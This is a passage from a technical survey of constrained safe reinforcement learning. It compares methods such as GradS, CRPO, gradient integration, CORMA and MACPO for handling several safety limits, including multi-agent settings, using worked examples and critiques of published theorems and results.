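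Conflicting constraints can still slow CRPO down. Suppose constraints 1 and 3 in the worked example are both violated. A unit step against g₁ lowers cost 1 by 1 but raises cost 3 by 0.9, and a unit step against g₃ then undoes most of the progress on cost 1. After both steps, each cost is only about 0.1 lower. During these steps, CRPO also discards any contribution from the reward gradient. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025), which adapts CRPO for teams, keeps the part of the task gradient that is at right angles to the gradient of the violated constraint.

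### What GradS achieved in simulation

Yao and colleagues tested the four methods on simulated robots in two benchmark suites. In the Circle tasks, a ball, car or drone earned reward for following a circular path. The two-cost versions penalised crossing a boundary and going too fast, and the three-cost versions also penalised going too slowly. The researchers expected the boundary and high-speed costs to be redundant and the two speed costs to conflict. They based this on intuition about the tasks, so the results alone do not establish how often the gradients actually conflicted.

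The experiments combined each method with four standard learning algorithms (PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG), and each result is an average over 5 training runs with different random seeds and 20 test episodes. The safety measure is the largest ratio of any cost to its limit, so a value above 1 means the agent broke at least one limit.

In the Car-Circle task with three costs, GradS had an average reward of 197.38 and a worst cost of 0.72. Random choice had a slightly higher reward, 212.99, but its worst cost was 1.44. Equal weighting had a reward of only 22.29 and a worst cost of 2.94. Following the worst violation also did badly on both measures, with a reward of 4.65 and a worst cost of 2.73.

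Several of the paper's other printed averages don't match the individual results. The table below gives recomputed averages for four more tasks. Each cell gives the reward, then the worst cost.

| Task | GradS | Equal weighting | Random choice | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle, 2 costs | 250.1 / 1.10 | 237.6 / 1.03 | 279.5 / 2.21 | 250.6 / 1.16 |
| Car-Circle, 2 costs | 216.7 / 1.11 | 141.8 / 2.05 | 220.9 / 1.76 | 156.8 / 1.01 |
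| Drone-Circle, 2 costs | 367.4 / 0.92 | 230.3 / 0.84 | 425.4 / 2.21 | 242.3 / 0.84 |
| Ball-Circle, 3 costs | 293.1 / 0.77 | 164.3 / 1.68 | 696.3 / 2.92 | 98.9 / 1.81 |

Two of the corrections matter. For Ball-Circle with two costs, the paper reports a reward of 200.61 for the worst-violation method, but the individual results average 250.61, which is level with GradS. For Ball-Circle with three costs, it reports 503.8 for random choice, but the correct average is 696.3.

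GradS looks best where the low-speed cost is present. With only two costs, its advantage is less consistent, and its average cost is slightly over the limit for both the ball and the car. Averages over the four learning algorithms can also mislead. In Car-Circle with two costs, for example, equal weighting had a worst cost of 5.57 with SAC but 0.61 to 1.03 with the other three. Across the five tasks and four algorithms, GradS was at or below the limit in 11 of 20 cases, equal weighting in 7, the worst-violation method in 6 and random choice in 3.

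At the same multipliers, GradS never gives a constraint more average weight than random choice does, yet its costs were much lower in all five tasks. Excluding constraints must therefore have helped in some way other than by weakening them. It may have restored the balance between a group of similar constraints and a lone one, or the smaller steps may have made the updates less noisy. The published comparisons can't separate these explanations.

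The second benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium, gave mixed results with PPO alone. On the two-cost task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, random choice had a slightly higher reward than GradS (31.35 against 30.57) and a slightly lower cost (1.03 against 1.11). Equal weighting had a reward of only 0.18 on that task.

Yao and colleagues also tested GradS with more constraints in Ball-Circle and found that it performed consistently. They made the extra constraints by slightly varying the speed thresholds and boundary positions. Such near-duplicates are the easiest case for a method that removes redundancy. GradS has to calculate a gradient for every constraint and compare the gradients in pairs, which means up to 45 comparisons per update for ten constraints. The paper lists this computation as a limitation.

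### What the convergence theorem leaves open

The paper includes a convergence theorem for GradS. Over T updates with step size α, it bounds the average squared length of the shaped constraint gradient by:

(C(θ₀) − C*) / (Tα) + G²(N_R + N_C) + αG²L/2

Here C(θ₀) is the starting cost, C* is the lowest cost, G is the maximum length of a constraint gradient, and L limits how quickly the gradients change. N_R and N_C are the average numbers of constraints that GradS excludes as redundant and as conflicting, respectively. More training shrinks the first term and a smaller step size shrinks the last, but the middle term remains as long as GradS keeps excluding constraints.

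In the worked example, GradS excludes two constraints at every update, so the middle term is 2G². But GradS uses only a third of one gradient, and the squared length of that third can't exceed G²/9 when the multipliers are 1. The theorem's bound is therefore at least 18 times looser than one that follows directly from its assumptions.

Even if the bound shrank to zero, it would not guarantee a feasible policy. A gradient of zero means small changes to the policy no longer lower the cost, which can happen at a local minimum well above the limit. The bound also includes neither the limits nor the reward. The evidence for GradS therefore comes from the experiments.

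### Conflict between reward and cost

In several 2026 methods, "gradient conflict" refers to a different problem, in which the step that raises reward also raises cost. These methods mainly use projection, which removes the part of the reward gradient that lies along the cost gradient. If the reward gradient is (1, 1) and the cost gradient is (1, 0), projection leaves (0, 1). A small step in that direction still raises the reward and leaves the cost roughly unchanged.

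Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a second component to this projected step. The component lowers the cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under, with a strength proportional to the distance from the limit. They raise the cost because, if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, the best feasible policy has a cost exactly at the limit. They prove that the cost converges to the limit from either side if the gradients are exact, the step sizes are suitable and the cost gradient never vanishes.

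Fan and colleagues tested the method with one cost on one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task. It earned more reward than CRPO and another gradient method, both of which kept the cost well below the limit. They caution that this result doesn't imply a general ranking of the methods.

Extending the idea to several costs would take more than adding a term for each one, because the best policy may not reach every limit. If the delivery robot from the previous section keeps its wear limit of 0.5 but its noise limit is loosened to 3, its best policy plays *a* 25% of the time and *b* the rest, which earns 8.5 with a noise of 1.5. Raising the noise further would require replacing *a* with *b*, which would reduce the reward toward 8, and the noise could never exceed 2.

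*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) merges several constraints before calculating any gradient. At each state, a smooth version of the maximum combines the violations into one number between 0 and 1. A learned function then predicts risk, meaning how this number will accumulate along the agent's future path. This leaves two directions for updating the policy, one that raises reward and one that lowers predicted risk. If they conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other and takes a weighted sum of what remains. The possible sums form the cone in the title. With exact gradients and a small enough step, every update made this way raises the reward and lowers the predicted risk, unless the two directions are exactly opposite.

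For constraints that must hold at every step, the merged signal is zero exactly when all of them hold, so merging preserves the definition of perfect safety. But it hides any conflict between the constraints, and it can't enforce a separate budget for each, just as a single limit on wear plus noise can't limit wear and noise separately.

The experiments don't test how the method handles competing constraints. The emergency-braking test has one constraint, that the car must not reach the obstacle. From 15 starting states, the method always stopped the car in time, and its cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum, compared with 39.44% for constrained policy optimisation. On four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Hao and colleagues report a single violation rate per task. The method had the lowest rate on three of them, including the racing-car task, where it earned less reward than some of the other methods.

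Projection also helps little when the two directions are almost opposite. At an angle of 170 degrees, it keeps only 17% of each direction's length. The cone method switches to lowering risk alone when the angle is close enough to 180 degrees. *KFCPO* (2025) also notes that projection can't fully remove such conflicts, and it blends the reward and cost gradients with weights that favour safety near the limit. Two other 2026 papers differ in where they resolve conflicts. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* projects only on samples that pass a feasibility test, and uses the rest only to improve safety and progress to the goal. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* compares gradients with respect to the agent's action, and uses the result to guide exploration.

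### Keeping every constraint in the calculation

In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) address conflict between costs directly. They object that the similarity GradS uses depends on how the engineer parameterises the policy. Their alternative, the Fisher metric, measures a step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. If the delivery robot's policy has a score for each action and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities, the ordinary gradients of wear and noise have a similarity of about −0.14 at the best mix under the original limits. Under the Fisher metric, the similarity is −0.33. A conflict threshold of 0.2 would flag the pair only under the Fisher metric, even though the policy meets both limits exactly.

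At each update, LOCU searches for the small step with the highest estimated reward that keeps every estimated cost within its limit. Lim and Yoo show that a best step always exists among combinations of the reward and cost gradients, rescaled by the Fisher metric. With ten constraints, the search therefore involves at most eleven numbers, however large the network is. LOCU first drops any constraint that no allowed step could violate. For example, it can leave out a constraint whose cost is 5 below its limit if the largest allowed step can raise that cost by at most 1.4.

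When gradients are nearly parallel, small estimation errors can cause large changes in the result of this calculation. LOCU groups such gradients and uses one from each group to set up its coordinates. Unlike GradS, it still enforces every constraint in the group. If the policy already breaks a limit, LOCU looks for a step that reduces the violations without breaking limits that currently hold.

Lim and Yoo tested LOCU with several costs, using constraint configurations from Yao and colleagues. They report that LOCU met every limit and lost around 21% of its return, both when the feasible region was narrow and when the constraints interacted strongly. The other methods frequently broke limits, and they lost 26–49% with a narrow feasible region and 13–32% with strong interaction. At least one of them lost less than LOCU under strong interaction, but a policy can more easily keep its return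 high if it may exceed its limits.

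## What can a learner do when it cannot meet every limit, or the limits change?

A policy can break its limits for different reasons, which need different remedies but all appear in the training log as a cost above its limit. There may be no policy that meets every limit. Feasible policies may exist, but training may start far from them, as it often does when a robot begins with random movements. Or the nearest feasible policy may be too far away to reach in one small update. For example, if the average cost is 100, the limit is 25 and an update can lower the cost by at most 5, no single update can reach the limit until the cost has fallen to 30.

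### When no policy meets every limit

If the delivery robot can no longer choose action *c*, in which it did nothing, it must always choose *a*, with a wear of 2, or *b*, with a noise of 2. Wear and noise then add up to 2 per step under every policy, while the limits of 0.5 on wear and 0.5 on noise allow a total of 1.

With a step size of 0.2, playing *a* raises the multiplier for wear by 0.3 and lowers the multiplier for noise by 0.1, and playing *b* does the reverse. Either way, the sum of the two multipliers rises by 0.2 per round, without limit. If they start at 5 and 4, they reach about 105 and 104 after 1,000 rounds. Throughout, the robot plays each action about half the time, so wear and noise both average 1, twice their limits.

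A designer can't tell what is wrong from growing multipliers alone, because they also grow when feasible policies exist but the learner hasn't found one yet. In the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, for example, the collision multiplier rose sharply, but that doesn't show whether the three targets were incompatible or the training fell short. If the limit is zero and the cost can't be negative, the update rule can never lower the multiplier, so every accidental cost raises it permanently. The multipliers also don't show which limit is at fault, since both rise at the same rate in the example. Once the multiplier on wear reaches 100, reducing wear by 0.1 counts as much as the whole reward for action *a*, so the learner nearly ignores reward.

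The dual function gives a clearer test, because it is an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. With Lagrange multipliers of 5 and 4, the bound is 4.5, but without action *c* every policy earns at least 8. No policy is therefore feasible, and the designer could know this in the first round. The test is less reliable with a neural network, which finds only an approximately best policy for the current multipliers. The estimated bound may then be too low, and the test may wrongly indicate that no policy is feasible.

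### Repairing every limit at once

When feasible policies exist but are out of reach of one update, the learner needs a way back. The original CRPO picks one violated constraint and lowers that cost. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, propose working on all the constraints together, which they call gradient integration. Like constrained policy optimisation, their algorithm takes the best nearby policy that meets every limit, if there is one. Otherwise it ignores reward and solves this problem for the step x:

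minimise ½ xᵀHx subject to gₖ · x ≤ −cₖ for every k

cₖ = min( √(2ε gₖᵀH⁻¹gₖ), Fₖ − dₖ + ζ )

The matrix H measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities, so the algorithm finds the step that changes behaviour least. The gradient of cost k is gₖ, its current value is Fₖ and its limit is dₖ. The threshold cₖ is the reduction that the step must achieve. It is normally the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, plus a small slack ζ that moves the policy past the edge and into the feasible region. But ε caps the size of an update, and the square root is the largest reduction an update of that size could achieve. Limiting the threshold to this value prevents a cost with a large gradient from dominating the step. For a cost already well below its limit, cₖ is negative, so the cost may rise a little.

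Satisfying all these conditions may take too large a step. The algorithm then shortens the step and keeps its direction.

Constraints 1 and 3 from the previous section, whose gradients were almost opposite, show the benefit of repairing constraints together. Suppose both costs are far over their limits, H is the identity matrix and the largest allowed step has length 1. The smallest step that lowers both costs by 1 has length of about 4.4, so the algorithm shortens it, and each cost falls by about 0.23. Two such steps lower each cost by about 0.45. Repairing the constraints one after the other, with one step each, lowers each cost by only about 0.1. If the gradients point the same way, the two approaches do equally well.

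Kim and colleagues prove that gradient integration meets every limit after finitely many updates, if the updates are small enough. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Each cost is a differentiable, convex function of the policy's parameters.
- The gradients don't change too abruptly.
- The eigenvalues of H stay above some positive number.
- Some policy keeps every cost below its limit by more than ζ.

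The first assumption is doubtful for a neural network, whose costs are rarely convex in its parameters. The paper defends it as common in research on learning several tasks at once. The last assumption fails in the paper's robot experiments. There the slack equals the smallest limit, so a policy would need a negative expected cost to satisfy the assumption, and the costs can't be negative. The theorem therefore doesn't cover those experiments.

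The theorem also doesn't cover limits that no policy can meet. For example, the robot may have to stay within 2 metres of each of two chargers that are 10 metres apart. If it starts far to the right, it moves left until it is nearly 2 metres past the nearer charger. Any useful step towards the other charger would then break the first limit, so the problem for x has no solution. If the costs are convex and the gradients exact, the lack of a solution proves that no policy meets every limit with a margin of more than ζ, which is more informative than a multiplier that keeps rising. For a neural network, it may only mean that the learner is stuck.

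The experiments trained three simulated legged robots, the four-legged Mini-Cheetah and Laikago and the two-legged Cassie, to follow speed commands. Two limits allowed the body to tilt more than 15 degrees, or to sink below a set height, in at most 2.5% of steps. The third allowed the feet to be off a set rhythm at most 40% of the time. On average, the next best method took 1.93 times as many steps as the new algorithm to meet all three limits. The new algorithm also had the highest reward and the fewest violations on every robot. The Lagrangian method in the comparison broke the limits and earned the least reward.

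The new algorithm also estimates costs differently from the algorithms it was compared with, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of gradient integration. A separate test changed only the repair method. With gradient integration, the learner met all the constraints sooner than when it repaired them in order from first to third, and its training curves were steadier. Kim and colleagues couldn't prove that gradient integration is faster in general. Their argument for a better worst case assumes that certain estimates follow a normal distribution, and they acknowledge that these estimates don't.

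The extra computation grows with the square of the number of constraints, but it was manageable with three. Training the Mini-Cheetah took 8.36 hours, compared with 6.54 hours for the closest earlier method and 16.41 hours for the Lagrangian method.

### Staying within the limits from the first episode

Gradient integration violates limits while it brings costs back within them, which may be unacceptable for a robot on a factory floor. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) explain that a learner can avoid violations throughout learning only if it starts with a policy whose expected costs are strictly below every limit, and knows those costs.

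The learner uses its data so far to propose a new policy and to calculate a pessimistic upper bound U on that policy's cost. At the start of each episode it chooses at random between the known safe policy and the new one. If the safe policy costs γ and the limit is τ, the probability of choosing the safe policy is:

ψ = (U − τ) / (U − γ) if U is above τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the limit is 25, the safe policy costs 10 and the bound on the new policy's cost is 40. Then ψ, the fraction of episodes that use the safe policy, is (40 − 25)/(40 − 10) = 0.5, and the average cost is at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25. When more data lowers the bound to 28, the learner needs the safe policy in only a sixth of episodes. With several limits, it uses the largest ψ that any of them requires.

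With high probability, the expected cost stays within every limit in all episodes and under the final policy. The shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes. These guarantees apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, including those with several rewards, such as speed and energy use, that a user weighs against each other.

"Zero violation" means only that the limit holds on average, over both the random choice of policy and the randomness of the run. In the example, an episode with the new policy may have an expected cost of up to 40, and the actual cost of a single episode may be higher. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's objection to mixtures of cautious and costly runs therefore also applies here.

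The bound on the shortfall also depends strongly on the safe policy's margin, τ − γ, because the bound's main term is proportional to 1/(τ − γ)². If the safe policy's cost were 24 instead of 10, the margin would be 1 instead of 15, and that term would be 225 times larger. The term shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, so offsetting the increase would take about 50,000 times as many episodes.

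If the learner knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can run that policy repeatedly until it has measured the margin reliably. Under the paper's stopping rule, this would take about 2,900 episodes in a problem with 10,000 episodes, two limits, a maximum total cost of 100, a margin of 15 and a 5% allowance for error. If the learner doesn't know a safe policy, the paper's method violates the limits to some extent, but the total violation doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

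Assuming a known safe policy is reasonable where engineers already have a cautious controller. Li and colleagues give the example of a rule-based driving program that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits. The assumption is less reasonable when limits conflict, because the safe policy must satisfy all of them. A car that drives very slowly, for example, may avoid collisions but break a limit on driving too slowly. Like Slater's condition, the assumption fails when a limit is zero.

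### When the limits change after training

A policy trained with an ordinary Lagrangian method suits the limits used in training. If a city later tightens its noise rules, the operator has to train the delivery robot again. Ni, You and colleagues (2026) aim to avoid this retraining in *CORMA* with a model that takes the limits as an input. The model learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs, without acting in the environment.

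The approach treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. The model receives the recent states and actions, the remaining budget for each cost and a target for the remaining reward. It predicts the action that the recorded agents took in similar circumstances. After each step, the program subtracts that step's costs from the corresponding budgets. The target is difficult to choose because, if it is too high for the remaining budgets, the model tends to copy runs that earned high rewards by breaking limits.

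CORMA sets the target with one small network, called an expert, for each constraint. An expert learns from runs that were in the cheaper half for its own cost and, among those, in the top fifth for reward. At each step it predicts a bell curve of achievable reward. A further network, the router, looks at the current state and the fraction of each budget that remains, and gives each expert a weight αᵢ. The weights add up to 1. CORMA multiplies the weighted curves together, which gives another bell curve with the mean:

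μ = (Σ αᵢμᵢ/σᵢ²) / (Σ αᵢ/σᵢ²)

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of expert i's prediction, so predictions with smaller standard deviations count for more. Suppose the collision expert predicts 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the speed expert predicts 60 with a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, the combined mean is 64. If the router raises the speed expert's weight to 0.8, the mean falls to about 61. Because the result is an average, it lies above the lowest prediction unless the experts agree. The formula doesn't ensure that the target is low enough for the tightest limit, and CORMA relies on the router and the action model to compensate.

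Ni and colleagues tested CORMA on simulated robots. The tasks limited collisions or leaving an area, high speed and, in the harder tasks, low speed. One experiment used 30 combinations of task and limits, all present in the training data. It compared CORMA with methods including CCAC, which also takes limits as an input, and CAPS, which trains several policies and switches between them. The table shows the number of combinations in which each method's average costs met every limit.

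| Method | Two limits (15 combinations) | Three limits (15 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 15 | 11 |
| CCAC | 15 | 5 |
| CAPS | 15 | 4 |
| CORMA without experts | 9 | 3 |
| CORMA with one shared expert | 2 | 0 |

With two limits, CORMA was no safer than CCAC or CAPS by this count, and its average reward was only slightly higher than CCAC's (82.8 against 80.7 on a scale of 0 to 100). Its advantage appeared with three limits. The last two rows suggest that this advantage depends on having a separate expert for each constraint. In its four failures, CORMA exceeded a limit by at most 9%.

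In another test, the researchers removed every recorded run that met all the target limits, so the model couldn't succeed by copying a whole run. CORMA still met the limits on all 12 tasks, while a version that used a Transformer to choose actions met them on 5. CORMA instead uses Mamba, a sequence model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of its input. CORMA took 0.005 seconds per decision, compared with 0.008 for an earlier Transformer method.

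The evidence on new limits is narrower. On nine tasks with three limits each, CORMA met limits that it hadn't seen in training, with the worst cost averaging 97% of its limit. But those limits differed from the training ones by at most 5%, measured as a root mean square across the three. CORMA also kept every cost within its limit under changes of up to 15%, but on only one task, in which a drone flies in a circle. Some of the changes made limits looser, and so easier to meet. These results don't show how CORMA would handle a much larger cut, such as halving a limit.

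The paper's theory doesn't fill the gap, because its bound on the extra cost grows with the square of the length of a run. If the model's errors add up to 0.001 per step and each step costs at most 1, the bound for a run of 1,000 steps is at least 999, when the highest possible cost is 1,000.

### When people have to choose

No algorithm can satisfy incompatible limits, so someone has to decide which limits may be exceeded. One option is for the designer to set a penalty for each unit of cost above a limit, which a primal-dual method applies by capping that limit's multiplier at the penalty. If the penalties are equal and above 1, the delivery robot without action *c* plays *a* 75% of the time. It then meets the noise limit exactly and exceeds the wear limit by 1, because *a* has a higher reward than *b*. If the wear penalty exceeds the noise penalty by more than 1, the whole excess moves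 to noise. A model such as CORMA could let a designer try looser limits without retraining, although Ni and colleagues tested only modest changes.

Another option is to rank the limits and meet the most important first. This avoids deciding how much wear a reduction in noise is worth, but if noise ranks above wear, it allows any amount of extra wear for the smallest reduction in noise. Kim and colleagues similarly treated some limits as more important than others in their robot experiments. They considered the rhythm of the feet inessential to safety and set its limit at 40%, close to the 50% that a robot scores without stepping, but kept the limits on tilt and height at 2.5%.

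The designer can also refuse to deploy the learned policy. The method of Li and colleagues does this automatically during training. It runs the known safe policy for the whole episode if even the most favourable estimates consistent with the data leave no feasible policy. Without a known safe policy, the system has to stay switched off, or people have to give up some other requirement. The delivery robot's limits became incompatible only when it was no longer allowed to do nothing, so its owner could let it stand idle again.

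## What changes when several learners act together?

An agent that stays within its limits can start to break them because another agent's behavior has changed. A delivery robot may be safe in a warehouse where the forklifts move slowly, then start colliding with them once they learn to drive faster, even though its own policy hasn't changed.

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov game. In the version that Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, work with, n agents see the same state and each picks its own action. The list of all n actions, called the joint action, determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state. All agents receive the same reward, and each also has its own costs and limits. If π stands for all the policies together, the problem is:

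maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢⱼ(π) ≤ dᵢⱼ for every agent i and each of its costs j

If each of ten robots has one limit on wear and one on noise, the team has twenty limits. Given the state, each agent draws its action independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. This kind of joint policy is called a product policy. Under a product policy, two robots can't use a shared coin toss to decide which goes through a door first.

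### Individual and shared costs

An individual cost belongs to one agent. Gu and colleagues let it depend on the state and on that agent's own action, as motor wear does. Other agents can still affect it later by changing the state. In their example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at that moment, but the disrupted traffic can put other cars at risk soon afterwards.

A shared cost is a single number for the whole team, such as the total damage in a warehouse. *DeCOM* (Yang, Jin and colleagues) limits the average cost across the team, and *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) also sets one limit for the team. An average over agents can hide a bad case, just as an average over runs can. For example, four robots with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 100 meet an average limit of 25. A shared cost also doesn't specify which agent it should be attributed to.

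A collision between two cars doesn't fit the definition of an individual cost, because it depends on what both drivers do. One workaround is to make the crash part of the next state and assign each driver the cost one step later. The cost then depends only on the state, which both drivers still influence.

### Training together, acting separately

A central controller could choose every agent's action, which would turn the game back into a constrained Markov decision process. But ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, almost 10 million, and the controller would need constant contact with all of them.

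Most methods in this section use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critics that estimate future reward and cost may use the whole state and every agent's actions. After training, the agents no longer need the critics, and each acts on its own observations plus any messages the design allows.

The main difficulty is non-stationarity, which central critics don't remove. To any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment, and because they are learning too, the probabilities of the next state keep changing. The agent estimates the cost of a new policy from data collected while the others followed their old policies. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) attributes part of the problem to limited observation, since an agent can't adjust to others that it can't see.

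### Two drivers at a junction

Suppose two drivers, A and B, each enter a junction independently with probability 0.1. They collide if both enter, so the collision probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is below the limit of 0.04.

Suppose two drivers each enter with probability 0.1, they collide if both enter, and the collision probability must not exceed 0.04. Driver A calculates that it can enter with probability 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Driver B does the same calculation. Each is right if the other stays at 0.1, but if both switch to 0.4, the collision probability is 0.16, four times the limit.

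To see where the error comes from, let A raise its probability by *a* and B by *b*:

(0.1 + a)(0.1 + b) = 0.01 + 0.1a + 0.1b + ab

A's estimate includes only 0.01 + 0.1a. It leaves out 0.1b, the effect of B's change alone, and ab, the added effect of both changing at once. When both changes are 0.3, the missing terms are 0.03 and 0.09.

When both drivers take smaller steps, ab shrinks with the square of the step size, but 0.1b shrinks only in proportion to it. If both drivers add 0.01, the collision probability rises by 0.0021, while each driver expects a rise of 0.001. Smaller updates add less risk, but both drivers still underestimate the increase by more than half.

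Updating in turn solves this. A updates first and sets its probability of entering to 0.4. B then recalculates using A's new probability and finds it can enter with probability at most 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1. B stays at 0.1, and the collision probability is exactly 0.04.

The driver that moves first gets all the spare risk, and the pair can also get stuck with a lower reward than the collision limit allows. Suppose the team earns 1 for each car that enters, so it now earns 0.5 on average. If A always entered and B entered with probability 0.04, the team would earn 1.04 with the same collision probability. But A can't enter more often until B enters less often, and B would lower the team's reward by doing so first.

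### How MACPO updates a team

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), the main algorithm of Gu and colleagues, extends the constrained policy optimisation of Achiam and colleagues to teams. In each round, the agents gather data with their current policies, and then the critics estimate reward and cost advantages. An action's reward advantage is how much more total reward it brings than the policy's average in the same state, and its cost advantage is the same comparison for cost.

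Next, the algorithm puts the agents in a random order, so that no agent always has first claim on the spare risk. It relies on a lemma that splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

Each term is the gain from one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over what the later agents might do. Suppose two robots get a reward of 10 if both lift a table and nothing otherwise, and each lifts half the time. Their average reward is 2.5. If the first robot lifts, the expected reward rises by 2.5 to 5. If the second then lifts too, the reward rises by another 5 to 10. The gains add up to 7.5, the full advantage of lifting together. Judging each robot separately against the other's original behavior would give only 2.5 + 2.5 = 5.

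The lemma holds for any reward. If every agent in turn chooses a policy whose expected term is at least zero, the sum is at least zero too. An agent that finds no improvement can keep its old policy, whose term is exactly zero. Each agent's objective also includes a penalty for moving away from its old policy, which turns this into a guarantee about the actual reward.

The costs come in through two conditions. An agent's own estimated costs must stay within its limits, and its new policy must stay within a certain distance of the old one. The algorithm measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both conditions come from a proposed bound on agent i's cost:

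new Cᵢ ≤ old Cᵢ + Lᵢ + νᵢ(D₁ + … + Dₙ)

νᵢ = 4γ × (largest cost advantage of agent i) / (1 − γ)²

Lᵢ is the estimated change in agent i's cost due to its own new policy, and D₁ to Dₙ are the largest KL divergences, over all states, between each agent's old and new policies. When an agent's turn comes, the algorithm takes the room each other agent has left under its limits and divides it by the matching ν. The agent's divergence may not exceed the smallest result.

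These steps are tiny. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 39,600. If another agent's cost is 5 below its limit, the allowed divergence is about 0.00013, which can shift an action's probability by at most 0.8 percentage points. If another agent's cost is at its limit, the agent being updated can't change its policy.

The algorithm Gu and colleagues ran therefore differs from the one in their theorem. It keeps the average divergence, rather than the maximum, within a fixed limit. It uses linear approximations of reward and cost near the current policy, then shortens the step until it improves the objective and satisfies the constraints on the sampled data. If the approximation leads to an infeasible policy, the algorithm takes a step that aims only to reduce cost, as in constrained policy optimisation. This recovery step handles only one constraint per agent.

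After each agent's update, the algorithm reweights the reward data for the next agent. If the first agent is now twice as likely to take the action recorded in a sample, that sample counts double. The second agent can then respond to the first agent's new policy without new data.

### Is every update safe?

Gu and colleagues state a theorem that, in the theoretical version, the reward never falls and every limit holds at every iteration. The theorem requires starting policies that already meet every limit. If one agent is already over its limit, the room left under that limit is negative, and the formula allows the other agents no step. The pseudocode nevertheless permits unsafe starting policies, and the experiments included them. The robots in those runs quickly learned to meet their limits, which is useful but different from never breaking them.

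The theorem also requires exact advantages in every state, which the critics can only estimate. It assumes that every agent sees the full state, but in the practical pseudocode each policy receives only its own agent's observation.

The bound has a more basic problem. Lᵢ accounts only for the agent's own policy change, so the other agents enter only through the KL terms. For small policy changes, a KL divergence shrinks with the square of the change, while one agent's effect on another's cost can shrink only in proportion to the change. At the junction, such quadratic terms could bound *ab* but not the linear term 0.1*b*.

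In the red-light example, suppose that whenever car A runs the light, car B gets caught in dangerous traffic at the next step and incurs a cost of 1, whatever B does. B's actions make no difference to its cost, so all its cost advantages are zero. Both L and ν are then zero for B, and the bound implies that B's cost can't rise. But if A goes from running the light 10% of the time to 40%, B's expected cost quadruples. The bound is therefore false as stated, and the proof doesn't establish that every update is safe. For the bound to hold, each agent's cost must depend directly only on its own action, and the other agents must also have no influence on that cost through later states. This rules out most of the problems that make teams difficult.

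Treating costs the way the algorithm treats reward can repair the bound. The lemma also applies to costs, so each agent could check how its new policy affects everyone's costs, given the new policies of the agents before it. Driver B did this when it recalculated with A's probability of 0.4.

The practical algorithm reweights the reward advantages after each agent's update, but not the cost advantages. Even if each driver at the junction incurred a cost for a crash one step later, B would still estimate its cost as if A entered with probability 0.1. The fixed cap on the size of an update limits the error, and the next batch of data would show the higher collision rate, which the recovery step could then lower. These safeguards may work well, but they correct violations after they happen.

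### MAPPO-Lagrangian

The second algorithm of Gu and colleagues, MAPPO-Lagrangian, replaces the constrained step with multipliers. Each agent has one multiplier for each of its costs and applies it to the cost advantages. The algorithm clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities to keep the policy from moving too far. If the clipping range is 0.2, an agent gains nothing from making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely in one update. MAPPO-Lagrangian thus avoids MACPO's calculations with a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters.

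The agents still update in random order, and the cost advantages still do not reflect the earlier agents' changes. In the published pseudocode, the multipliers also reset to zero each time an agent starts an update, then have a fixed number of steps to rise. Gu and colleagues used five steps and acknowledge that this can be too few early in training.

In tests where different agents controlled different body parts of a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles, MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, while MACPO's costs fell more steadily. Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, found that MAPPO-Lagrangian depended heavily on its multiplier settings, which they had to change for different kinds of task. They add that nobody knows whether the method has any guarantee against large constraint violations. Using multipliers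 is justified for a single agent because the duality gap is zero, but the gap can be nonzero for a team.

### A simpler constrained update

The method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023, MAFOCOPS, keeps MACPO's updates in turn but avoids its matrix calculations. It first works out the best new policy for an agent as if the policy could be any set of probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((R − λK) / τ)

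R is the action's reward advantage, K is its cost advantage, λ is the multiplier and τ controls how far the policy moves. The method then trains the agent's network to approximate these probabilities.

Suppose an agent takes a risky action 20% of the time. The action's reward and cost advantages are both 1, while those of the safe alternative are both −0.25. With τ = 1, the risky action's probability rises to 47% if the multiplier is 0, stays at 20% if it is 1, and falls to 7% if it is 2.

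The multiplier follows the usual update rule but has a maximum value. In practice, Zhao and colleagues choose τ by hand, although in the exact solution it would change at every update. Their claim that violations are approximately capped relies on the same kind of cost bound as MACPO, so the red-light example undermines it too.

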